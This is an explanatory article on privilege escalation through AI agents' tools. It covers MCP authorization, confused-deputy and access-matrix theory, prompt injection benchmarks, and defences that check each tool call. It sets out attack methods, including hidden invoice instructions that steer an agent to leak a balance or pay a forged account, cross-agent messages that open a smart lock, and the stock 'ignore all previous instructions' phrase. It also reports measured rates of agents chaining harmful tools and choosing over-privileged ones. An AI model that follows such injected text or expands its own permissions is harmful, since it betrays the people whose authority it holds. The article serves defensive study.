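# Privilege escalation through AI agents' tools, and the licences and policy rules that limit it

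## Agents, tools and delegated authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, query a database, move money or run code. Whoever sets up the agent gives it permission to use some of these tools, and each permission is called a grant. In computer security, privilege escalation means that a program or person gains powers that nobody meant to give them. Agents are prone to it because the model chooses each action based on the text it has just received, including text written by strangers. Engineers limit this risk mainly with licences and policy rules. A licence switches on a tool for one purpose and a limited time. Policy rules determine in advance whether a tool call is allowed, held for a person's approval or refused.

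A small firm might, for example, use an AI office assistant to pay its bills. The assistant has five tools, which let it read incoming invoices, check the balance of the firm's bank account, send money from that account, send email, and edit its own settings, including its payment limit. Each tool has an obvious use, and a human bookkeeper would have much the same powers, except perhaps the power to change their own payment limit.

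### How a tool call works

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the simple loop inside an agent. The software keeps a running text called the context, which holds the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, and every tool call so far with its result. At each step, the software feeds the whole context to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

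Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the March invoice from a paper supplier. The model produces structured text with the name of the payment tool, an account number and an amount. The payment goes through only if the surrounding software turns that text into a request to the bank and the request carries a valid credential, such as a key or an access token. The bank cannot see the model's context, so it cannot tell a payment the user wanted from one the model picked up somewhere else.

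Much of this traffic now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, by the company's own count. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host is the AI application, a server is a program that offers tools, and the host runs one client for each server it connects to. Each client first asks its server for a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The host merges these lists into a single registry and shows it to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model.

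Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification page, describes tools in MCP as "model-controlled" by design, meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. The page recommends ("SHOULD") that a person always be able to deny a call, but it requires ("MUST") servers to validate inputs and control access.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the protocol's *Authorization* page (2026). When a remote server uses it, the client attaches an access token to every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token is valid and was issued specifically for that server. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the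 keys that the surrounding system makes available to it.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and ambient authority

Two old principles of security engineering apply here. Least privilege means a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, and nothing can bypass the check.

MCP partly supports least privilege. Clients should request only the scopes they need, and when a token lacks a required scope, the server should return an error that lists what is missing. The client should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing ones, so that it keeps permissions that other operations depend on. As a result, an agent's authority tends to grow during a session.

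The written rules support complete mediation better, since every request carries the token and the server has to validate it each time. The guidance on objects such as shopping carts and open browser sessions follows the same idea. A server may give the model an identifier for such an object, but if the server authenticates its callers, the identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization at every use.

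A token with the scope to send money is valid for any payment within that scope, whatever prompted it. Standing permission that any call can use is called ambient authority. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) argue in *AGENTCAP* that it merges two decisions that secure systems keep separate: which action to take and whether anyone has authorized it. An agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so by choosing an action, the model in effect authorizes it. In one of their controlled scenarios, the task needed four permissions, but under ambient authority the agent held all eight that existed. They also point out that the November 2025 revision of MCP's authorization standard specifies no checks on a call's purpose or the origin of its arguments.

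Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of agents in general. An operating system isolates programs from one another and gives each one limited rights, but an agent by default runs as a single party with full access to all its tools and data, and can call any tool at any time.

### Prompt injection

Ambient authority matters more because the model cannot reliably limit itself to its user's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. A prompt injection attack exploits the weakness by planting instructions in text that the model will read. The instructions may be in the user's own input (direct injection) or in material that a tool fetches, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). Indirect injection is the greater worry for an agent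 with tools.

Kim and colleagues compare this problem to an earlier one in conventional software. Attackers used to insert code into a program disguised as data, and processor makers and operating system developers responded by marking regions of memory as non-executable. No equivalent protection exists for a model's context, where every token can affect the output.

Suppose the March invoice contains an extra instruction in small type to email the current account balance to the attacker's address before payment. The model has to read the invoice, and if it follows the instruction, it proposes a balance check and then an email. The software runs both with valid credentials and emails the balance figure to the attacker, without any password leaking or any check failing. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf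 of someone who has none.

### Two definitions of escalation

Did the assistant escalate its privileges when it sent that email? The answer depends on the definition, and the literature has two.

The classical definition of privilege escalation is action outside the permissions granted. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a defence called SEAGENT, describes the standard cases. A low-privilege user on a Linux machine exploits a bug to become the administrator (vertical escalation) or to get at another user's files (horizontal escalation). On an Android phone, an app without permission to read the location obtains it through another app that has permission. By this standard the assistant did nothing wrong, because it used only permissions it had been granted, one to check the balance and one to send email.

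Kim and colleagues do call such an attack privilege escalation, because the attacker has obtained the firm's data without any right to it. They are still using the classical definition, but they apply it to the attacker's grants instead of the agent's. Anyone who uses it has to specify whose grants they mean.

Ji and colleagues propose a stricter definition that does not mention grants. An agent escalates if, at any step, it takes an action outside *T(q)*, the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil the user's request *q*. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents. A tool call includes its arguments, so a payment of the right amount to the wrong account falls outside the set.

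The cases below show how the two definitions differ. In each, the request is to pay the March invoice, and the assistant's grant covers payments up to €1,000.

| What the assistant does | Outside its grants? | Outside what the request needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the €480 due to the supplier | No | No |
| Emails the balance to a stranger, following a hidden line in the invoice | No | Yes |
| Sends the €480 to an account number that an attacker wrote into the invoice | No | Yes |
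| Opens the payroll folder, for which it has no grant, through a fault in the file server | Yes | Yes |
| Pays a March invoice of €1,400, because a fault in the payment software lets it exceed its limit | Yes | No |

The stricter definition is needed for cases like the second and third rows, because an agent with generous grants can do a great deal of harm without exceeding them. But "stricter" is slightly misleading, since this definition doesn't cover the last row, where the user wanted the payment and the task required it, but the agent exceeded the firm's limit. Each definition covers cases the other doesn't, so a firm that cares about its payment limits needs both.

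The weak point of the stricter definition is *T(q)*, the minimal set of actions for a request. Ji and colleagues concede that only an oracle could supply it and that it is often not known in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay whatever falls due this week, the necessary payments depend on invoices that nobody has opened yet. Taken literally, the definition also counts trivial actions as escalations, such as a needless second check of the balance. Some requests also have several equally short solutions, so there is no single minimal set to compare against.

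Even a rough guess at the tools a task needs can limit attacks. In an experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, the model chose its tools before it saw any untrusted data, and the rest were withheld. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell to 7.5%. The method fails when the result of one tool call determines what has to happen next, or when the tools the task needs are enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. The forged account number is such a case, because paying the invoice and stealing the money both require the payment tool. To catch the forgery, the model would also have to predict the tool's arguments, but the correct account number would normally come from the invoice, which the attacker has altered. The number therefore has to be checked against an independent record, such as a list of known suppliers.

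Ji and colleagues also narrow their problem by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them, but their formula does not include that limit. An assistant that is asked to pay one invoice and pays three, because the other two looked overdue, has escalated in the formula's stricter sense even though no attacker was involved.

### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent test

Most measurements of defences in this field come from two benchmarks of 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both test indirect prompt injection.

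AgentDojo simulates four working environments: an office suite with email and calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have about 70 tools and 97 user tasks. One task, which is very close to the office assistant's job, is to pay a bill stored in a text file. Each environment also has a set of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals yield 144 cases, and the four environments together yield 629. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the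 state of the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a language model as judge because a good injection might fool the judge too.

They report three numbers:

- Benign utility, or utility on clean tasks, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.
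- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

None of the three measures means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero, and an incompetent agent comes close. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

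*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler and more artificial test, which combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions call for direct harm, such as unlocking the front door, and 32 call for stealing data. Each case starts after the agent has called the tool needed for the user's request and received a result containing the attacker's instruction. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool, while data theft succeeds only if the agent both fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker. Each case also has an enhanced version, which adds a stock phrase before the attacker's instruction telling the model to ignore all previous instructions.

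Zhan and colleagues usually report attack success among valid outputs, excluding responses too garbled to classify, so that a model does not score better by producing nonsense. Their main measure does not capture whether the agent completed the user's own task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to build 51 clean cases to measure this on InjecAgent.

Agents remain vulnerable to attack, although the 2024 scores are out of date. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-5.4 without added protection, attacks succeeded in 33.23% of 949 AgentDojo cases and 11.95% of InjecAgent cases. Against the older GPT-4o, the rates were 45.63% and 23.24%. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning effort set to none, so a deployed agent might do better.

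Both benchmarks are more relevant to the stricter definition than to the classical one, because the attacker's goal lies outside the user's request but the agent usually has the tools to achieve it. They cover only part of the stricter definition, because every case involves an attacker. An assistant that pays two extra invoices on its own initiative would not raise the attack success rate on either benchmark. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly simple. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, adds longer workflows and helpful third-party instructions. A defence that discards every instruction in a document could score well on AgentDojo and still be of little use to an office where many invoices include payment instructions.

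## How separate permissions combine into a power nobody granted

The office assistant is allowed to check the firm's bank balance and send email. It can therefore tell any stranger how much money the firm has, although nobody explicitly granted it this power and whoever set it up may never have thought of it. The attacker who doctored the March invoice exploited this combination, but it existed before the invoice arrived.

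### Common kinds of combination

In the most familiar case, an agent combines a tool that reads private data with a tool that sends data out. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this capability chaining and gives the example of a file reader and an email tool. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which nothing leaves the organisation. A database tool with strict access controls passes confidential records to a planning tool with only the controls meant for ordinary internal data.

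Permission to save files in just one folder can also let an agent run any code. If a server runs every script in that folder each night, the agent can save a script there, and it will run with the server's permissions. The server may not be one of the agent's tools, so a reviewer who reads only the tool list can't notice the problem.

Sometimes a tool's output is itself a permission. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine a task that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, amount and delivery receipt are in order, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A spending limit doesn't help much, because some resources are free. An agent could sign up for four free workers when its task allows one, without spending anything. Zhu and Wang propose withholding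 each new credential until it passes a separate check.

Finally, a tool may let an agent change its own permissions. The assistant can get around its €1,000 payment limit by using its settings tool to raise the limit. A setting that switches an agent from read-only to autonomous operation needs protection for the same reason.

### Working out what an agent can reach

All of these cases fit a simple model called reachability. The model starts with the powers the agent has been granted, then repeatedly adds every power that follows from those it already holds, until there are none left to add.

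In symbols, let *H*₀ be the granted set. A rule *A → c* means that an agent holding every power in the set *A* can also exercise the power *c*. Each round computes

*H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ ∪ { *c* : there is a rule *A → c* with *A* ⊆ *H*ᵢ }

and the procedure stops when *H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ. It always stops if the list of possible powers is finite, because every round except the last adds at least one.

For the office assistant, four rules are enough to show how this works:

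- Checking the balance and sending email together allow the assistant to reveal the balance to outsiders.
- Reading invoices and sending email together allow it to reveal what suppliers charge.
- Editing settings and paying up to €1,000 together allow it to pay any amount.
- Checking the balance and paying any amount together allow it to empty the account in a single payment.

| Round | Powers added |
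|---|---|
| Start | Read invoices, check the balance, pay up to €1,000, send email, edit settings |
| 1 | Reveal the balance, reveal suppliers' prices, pay any amount |
| 2 | Empty the account in a single payment |
| 3 | None, so the procedure stops |

The firm granted the assistant five powers, but the assistant now has nine. Under these rules, the last one needs all three of the balance check, the payment tool and the settings tool. It appears only in round 2 because the assistant first has to gain the power to pay any amount.

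The firm can also use the table to decide which grant to withdraw. Without the settings tool, the assistant can no longer pay more than the payment limit or empty the account all at once, though it can still reveal the balance and the prices. Paying bills never requires changing the limit, so the firm loses nothing by withdrawing this tool. Withdrawing email would stop both disclosures, but the assistant may need email to query a bill. The firm might do better to let it write only to known suppliers.

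Reachability analysis can overstate an agent's reach, because it assumes that the agent never loses a power along the way. It can also understate that reach, because it covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. Nor does it track how many times the agent uses a power. Without changing its settings, the assistant could empty the account through a long series of €1,000 payments, which only a rule that covers several calls together could prevent.

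### Why reviewing tools one at a time misses this

Each of the assistant's tools, except perhaps the settings tool, would probably pass a review on its own. Reviewing combinations quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible triples. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could check the 40 tools in a working day, but the pairs would take 130 hours and the triples more than 1,600. A forty-first tool would add another 40 pairs and 780 triples.

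Checking tools only in pairs isn't safe either. Schneider and colleagues give an example with three network zones, A, B and C. One tool may run in A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair of tools has a zone in common, but no zone is open to all three, so a check of pairs would approve a combination that breaks the rules.

Software can check combinations of any number of tools if each tool is labelled once. The label records, among other things, how sensitive the tool's data is and whether the tool can send data outside. Forty tools need only 40 labels. Schneider and colleagues tried this on a catalogue of 32 tools. Their system rejected 90.7% of the 4,960 possible triples in its default mode and 47.4% in a more permissive mode. They note that these rates depend on how the labels are distributed across the catalogue and that some rejected triples could be useful for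 legitimate work, so the rates don't estimate how many triples are dangerous.

### The undecidability result of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman

Computer scientists studied the general form of this problem in the 1970s. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) observed that supposedly secure systems were often broken within hours, and that simple protection rules could interact in complex ways that informal arguments overlooked.

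*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also have columns, since one program can hold rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command changes the table if certain rights are present, using a fixed list of operations that can add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, a command can check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it.

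A right *leaks* if a command enters it in a cell that did not contain it before. A starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks are often harmless, as when someone shares a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. They proved that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine it for every system and every starting table.

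The proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues let one subject stand for each cell of the tape and recorded the cell's symbol as a right the subject holds over itself. Another such right marks the machine's position and current state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others, and whenever the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will do so, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

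For agents, this means no checker can take any collection of tools and permissions and always determine correctly whether a right can leak. It doesn't rule out checking one particular agent, or a whole class of simple ones. Harrison and colleagues made the same point about operating systems, writing that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify them. They gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems too limited to be interesting. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. The main proof stands because the errors concern the complexity of the single-operation case and a link between two versions of the safety question.

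The theorem does not apply to the office assistant because the assistant's list of powers is fixed. The proof depends on creating new subjects without limit, and safety becomes decidable once commands can no longer create anything. Deciding it can still be very slow. Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. The round-by-round procedure is fast only because it ignores any loss of powers, which occasionally causes a false alarm.

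Agents that open accounts, obtain credentials or start other agents make creation unlimited again. Zhu and Wang therefore do not claim to solve the general problem, and they restrict their system to registered kinds of resources. Acharya and Gupta likewise claim only that, for finite-state systems, it is decidable whether an agent stays within its permissions. They have not implemented their framework.

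### The take-grant model

The take-grant model was a response to the undecidability result. Instead of allowing any commands at all, it fixes a small set of rules and asks what can happen under those. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws the permissions as a graph, with subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Two of the rights are special, *take* and *grant*, and there are four rules:

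- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* holds.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights that it holds.

Only subjects can apply these rules, but the rules still have surprising consequences, as one of Snyder's examples shows. Suppose *a* has the grant right over *c*, and *c* holds a right over *b* that *a* lacks. The grant right only lets *a* pass rights to *c*, but *a* can get the right over *b* through a new object. First, *a* creates *d*, keeps take and grant rights over it, and gives *c* the grant right over *d*. Then *c* places its right over *b* in *d*, and *a* takes it out. A firm could run into the same problem with two agents if one may pass permissions to the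 other and both can use a shared credential store.

In a graph that contains only subjects, a subject *p* can obtain a right over *q* exactly when some subject *s* already holds that right and a path of take and grant arrows connects *p* to *s*. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that a computer can check this in linear time, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. Graphs that also contain passive objects need more complicated conditions, but Snyder reports a linear-time test for them as well.

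This makes take-grant attractive for a group of agents that pass permissions to one another. It has so few rules that a fast answer is possible even though the agents can create new things without limit. But the answer is correct only for systems that follow those rules. Take-grant cannot express a €1,000 limit, an expiry date or a purpose, so an engineer who needs any of these has to leave them out and accept a cruder answer, or use a richer model and lose the guarantee of speed.

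The test also assumes that every subject cooperates. That may be too pessimistic for human users, who have reasons to refuse, but it is sensible for agents that a stranger's text can steer. Snyder also analysed theft, in which the original holder of a right never grants that right to anyone. An attacker may still trick the holder into taking some other step that makes the theft possible.

Both classical results concern the transfer of rights, so they suit new credentials and edited permissions but fit the emailed balance less well. The stranger who receives the balance gains no right to the bank account, so the access matrix doesn't change. To cover this case, an engineer has to add disclosure to the model as a separate power, as the office assistant's rules do.

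### How often agents carry out harmful combinations

Reachability shows what an agent could do, but experiments are needed to find out what agents actually do. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) expresses the risk of a path through several tools as *r = a × q*, where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path and *q* is the probability that doing so ends in harm.

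The main experiment paired two skills, which are reusable packages that teach an agent a procedure. One skill could only look things up, and the other could change something, such as access permissions, a network configuration or a scheduled task. The experiment covered 150 such cases in a simulated environment, with five trials each. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the agent changed the same thing it had found with the look-up skill.

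With the lookup skill alone, no attack succeeded, and with the other skill alone the average rate was 1.4%. With both skills and an ordinary request that did not mention chaining them, it was 33.6%. Part of this contrast is built into the test, since a skill that only reads cannot change anything by itself. The differences between models are more informative:

| Model | Attack success with both skills |
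|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |

The two GPT models show that a newer model is not necessarily safer. Explicitly telling the agents to use both skills raised the average only slightly, to 35.9%, so they mostly did not need the instruction.

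Low scores in the first experiment did not carry over to another kind of combination. Xie and colleagues also asked agents to install a harmful skill, sometimes after a security-review skill had assessed it favourably. On average, the agents installed the harmful skill in 1.1% of trials without the assessment and 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score in the first experiment, installed it in none of 401 trials without the assessment and in all 401 with it. In a third experiment, where the agent had to decide on risky requests, approvals rose from 15.7% to 34.0% when a skill supplied advice that sounded like authorization but wasn't. That effect was smaller and varied between models, and GPT-5.4 became slightly more cautious.

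Xie and colleagues built their cases so that a harmful path existed, then measured how often agents took it, so their result doesn't mean that a third of all skill pairs are dangerous. There is much less evidence on how common such paths are in real collections. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who searched 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which appeared only when tools were combined. This is a strong argument against testing tools only in isolation, but it doesn't establish what share of combinations are harmful.

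A single skill can also make an agent less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without benign skills, using the same requests, tools and environments. Across five models and three benchmarks, agents with the skills carried out harmful requests less safely. Some also committed violations along the way that a measure of completed attacks would not count.

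### Agents that choose more power than they need

Every tool on the list extends what an agent can do, even if it was added only as a fallback. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents avoid such tools. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open email and files. Although the agent has permission to use the broader tool, choosing it is privilege escalation by Ji and colleagues' definition, but not by the classical one. The tests involve no attacker, so they cover behaviour that AgentDojo and InjecAgent leave out.

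The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 scenarios. Each gives the agent three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The lower-privilege tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. A case counts against the agent if, within five turns, it uses a higher-privilege tool while a suitable lower-privilege one remains untried. Six of the eleven models tested did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

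Errors were the main trigger for some models. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 cases, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. This standard is fairly strict, since a person might well try something else after two failures, and the agent cannot know that the third lower-privilege tool would work. Still, outages are common, and a connection error is no reason to think that the task needs an administrator's powers.

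Agents may choose over-privileged tools partly because they don't know how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added the privilege level to each tool's description. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the agents mainly escalated after trying the standard tools. The more powerful tools were still available, and only removing or blocking them would have prevented their use.

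## How an agent's authority is used for the wrong purpose

An agent can do harm with a single tool it is authorized to use if the wrong party decides how the agent uses it. An agent misused in this way is called a confused deputy. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

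### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and saved them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", a standing permission to write to any file in SYSX for any purpose.

SYSX also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

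Every permission was valid. The user could run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler could write in SYSX. If the compiler had used only the user's authority, the operating system would have blocked access to the billing file. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. It could not specify to the operating system which authority applied to a particular file.

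Hardy considers several repairs and finds fault with all of them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject any file in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then a programmer would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

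He came to prefer capabilities. A capability identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use the file. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for that file, so the trick would fail without anyone checking file names.

### Agents as confused deputies

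When the office assistant pays a forged account number, it is in the same position as the compiler. The firm authorized it to send money, but the attacker chose the account, and the bank received a valid request. Like the name of the billing file, an account number is text anyone can write down, and it becomes dangerous only when the assistant uses its authority to act on it.

An agent is harder to fix than the compiler was. The compiler had separate code for saving statistics and writing debugging output, so once the new system call existed, a programmer could label each step with the authority it should use. A model generates all of its tool calls from one context that mixes the firm's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's invoice. The model itself would have to choose whose authority each call should use, and the invoice can influence that choice.

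An agent can become a confused deputy even if nobody injects any text. Suppose a company provides one agent for all its staff, with more access than most of them have. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks this agent to list everyone's salary. The employee has no right to open the personnel database, but the agent has, because it also does administrative work. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the problem arises whenever

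(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

The agent may have identified the employee correctly and understood the request, but it goes wrong by answering with its own permissions instead of the employee's. This case is probably the closest to Hardy's, since the compiler's user was also a legitimate user of the system.

The stricter definition of privilege escalation does not cover an employee's request for everyone's salary, because the agent does have to read the salaries to fulfil it. To recognise the problem, one has to check what the employee has permission to see.

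Letting the agent do only what both it and the user have permission to do would stop the salary request, but it would also prevent much of a deputy's useful work. An employee who may not see individual salaries might still need the department's total, which the agent can work out only by reading them. Tymshare's compiler likewise had to write a statistics file that its users had no right to change. The company therefore has to decide which of the agent's powers each user can use and for what purpose. It also has to stop those powers from growing when one agent passes work to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) does this by letting each delegation narrow the original grant but never widen it.

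### Five routes to a misused tool

Ji and colleagues identify five ways an attacker can cause an escalation. They found them by going through every type of event in their formal model of an agent system. In this model, an agent receives user queries, tool results and retrieved documents, and produces tool calls and messages to other agents.

| Route | Who is behind the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
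| User queries | Someone who may talk to the agent but has no right to what they ask for | A house guest tells the home assistant to open the front door |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the material that a tool fetched | A supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever can add text to a collection that the agent searches | An attacker plants an instruction in the agent's stored notes |
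| Messages between agents | Another agent, or whoever influences it | A search agent asks a lock agent to open the door |
| Untrusted agents | Whoever wrote the agent's hidden instructions | An installed agent uses its own tools for its author's ends |

An agent's long-term memory usually works by retrieving documents. The software searches a store of earlier material for passages that resemble the current request and adds them to the context. Text that an attacker plants in that store can therefore take effect in a later task unrelated to the attacker.

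The list is complete only if, as Ji and colleagues assume, the tools come from a trusted source and the attacker can't alter the language model. A malicious tool or a tampered model would be another route for attack.

The first three routes were tested in a smart home where guests can leave messages but may not open the front door or give anyone else access. In each test the agent had a published defence. With SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the attack was still practical when a guest's instruction arrived together with the owner's. IsolateGPT separates the tools from one another under a central planner, but planted text that reached the planner led the agent to open the door.

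A third defence, CaMeL, uses only the user's request to decide which tools to call and in what order, so text from outside cannot change the plan. In one test, a user asked it to give her daughter access to the house, using the identity number in a recent message. An attacker's text in that message supplied a different number, so the system called the right tools in the right order but gave access to the wrong person. As with the forged account number, the attacker changed only an argument passed to a tool.

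### Who held which authority in the smart-lock demonstration

The other two routes exist only when there are several agents. To show them, Ji and colleagues used AIOS-AutoGen, a platform on which a message from one agent goes to all the others. A user had an agent that controlled the locks at home and then installed a web browser application from an outside supplier, which came with its own search agent. Authority was divided as follows:

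- The user had the right to unlock the front door but had not asked any agent to do so.
- The lock agent had the tool that unlocks the door.
- The search agent had a web search tool and could send messages to the other agents.
- The supplier had no rights over the house but had written the search agent's instructions, which the user could not see.

When the user ran an ordinary search, the search agent asked the other agents to unlock the door, and the lock agent did so. Both agents used only tools they had permission to use, but the lock agent treated another agent's message as a request from the user. On this platform, an agent that could message the lock agent could in effect open the door, though a review of the search agent's tools would have found only a web search.

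Ji and colleagues found that the attack doesn't require a malicious supplier. A benign search agent could produce the same result by passing on an instruction from a web page, so vetting agents before installation would not be enough. They also reproduced the attack on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents write to one another directly. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it would. Their defence, SEAGENT, addresses the attack by tracing the chain of messages that led to a call.

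### What agent frameworks check before running a call

The software that runs an agent's tool calls could still refuse the harmful ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) investigates whether it does. The paper distinguishes between capability gating, which determines which tools an agent can choose from, and per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call may run with the arguments it contains.

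Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three had capability gating, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it.

LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They can check the format of those arguments, but this won't catch a payment to a thief whose account number has the same format as a supplier's. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted powers, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model has chosen. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may carry out checks of its own. He does not call the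 toolkits' lack of such checks a vulnerability, because they leave the job to the developer, who can add a policy check or a human approval step.

To show the consequences, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain tool that changes the bank account that receives a merchant's income, and connected it to a mock payment system. A fixed tool call stood in for the output of a compromised model. LangChain ran the call and changed the account to the attacker's. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check calls before they run, blocked the same call because the new account was not on the merchant's verified list.

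ScopeGate refuses a call unless it passes every check that applies to it:

- The policy must list the tool.
- Any restricted argument, such as an account number, must have a permitted value.
- A payment must be a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
- Where the policy demands it, a call that changes something must come with a key that guards against repeats.

An error during any check also causes a refusal. No model may write or update the policy, even indirectly, because an injection that can change the account number in a call could otherwise also change the list of verified accounts.

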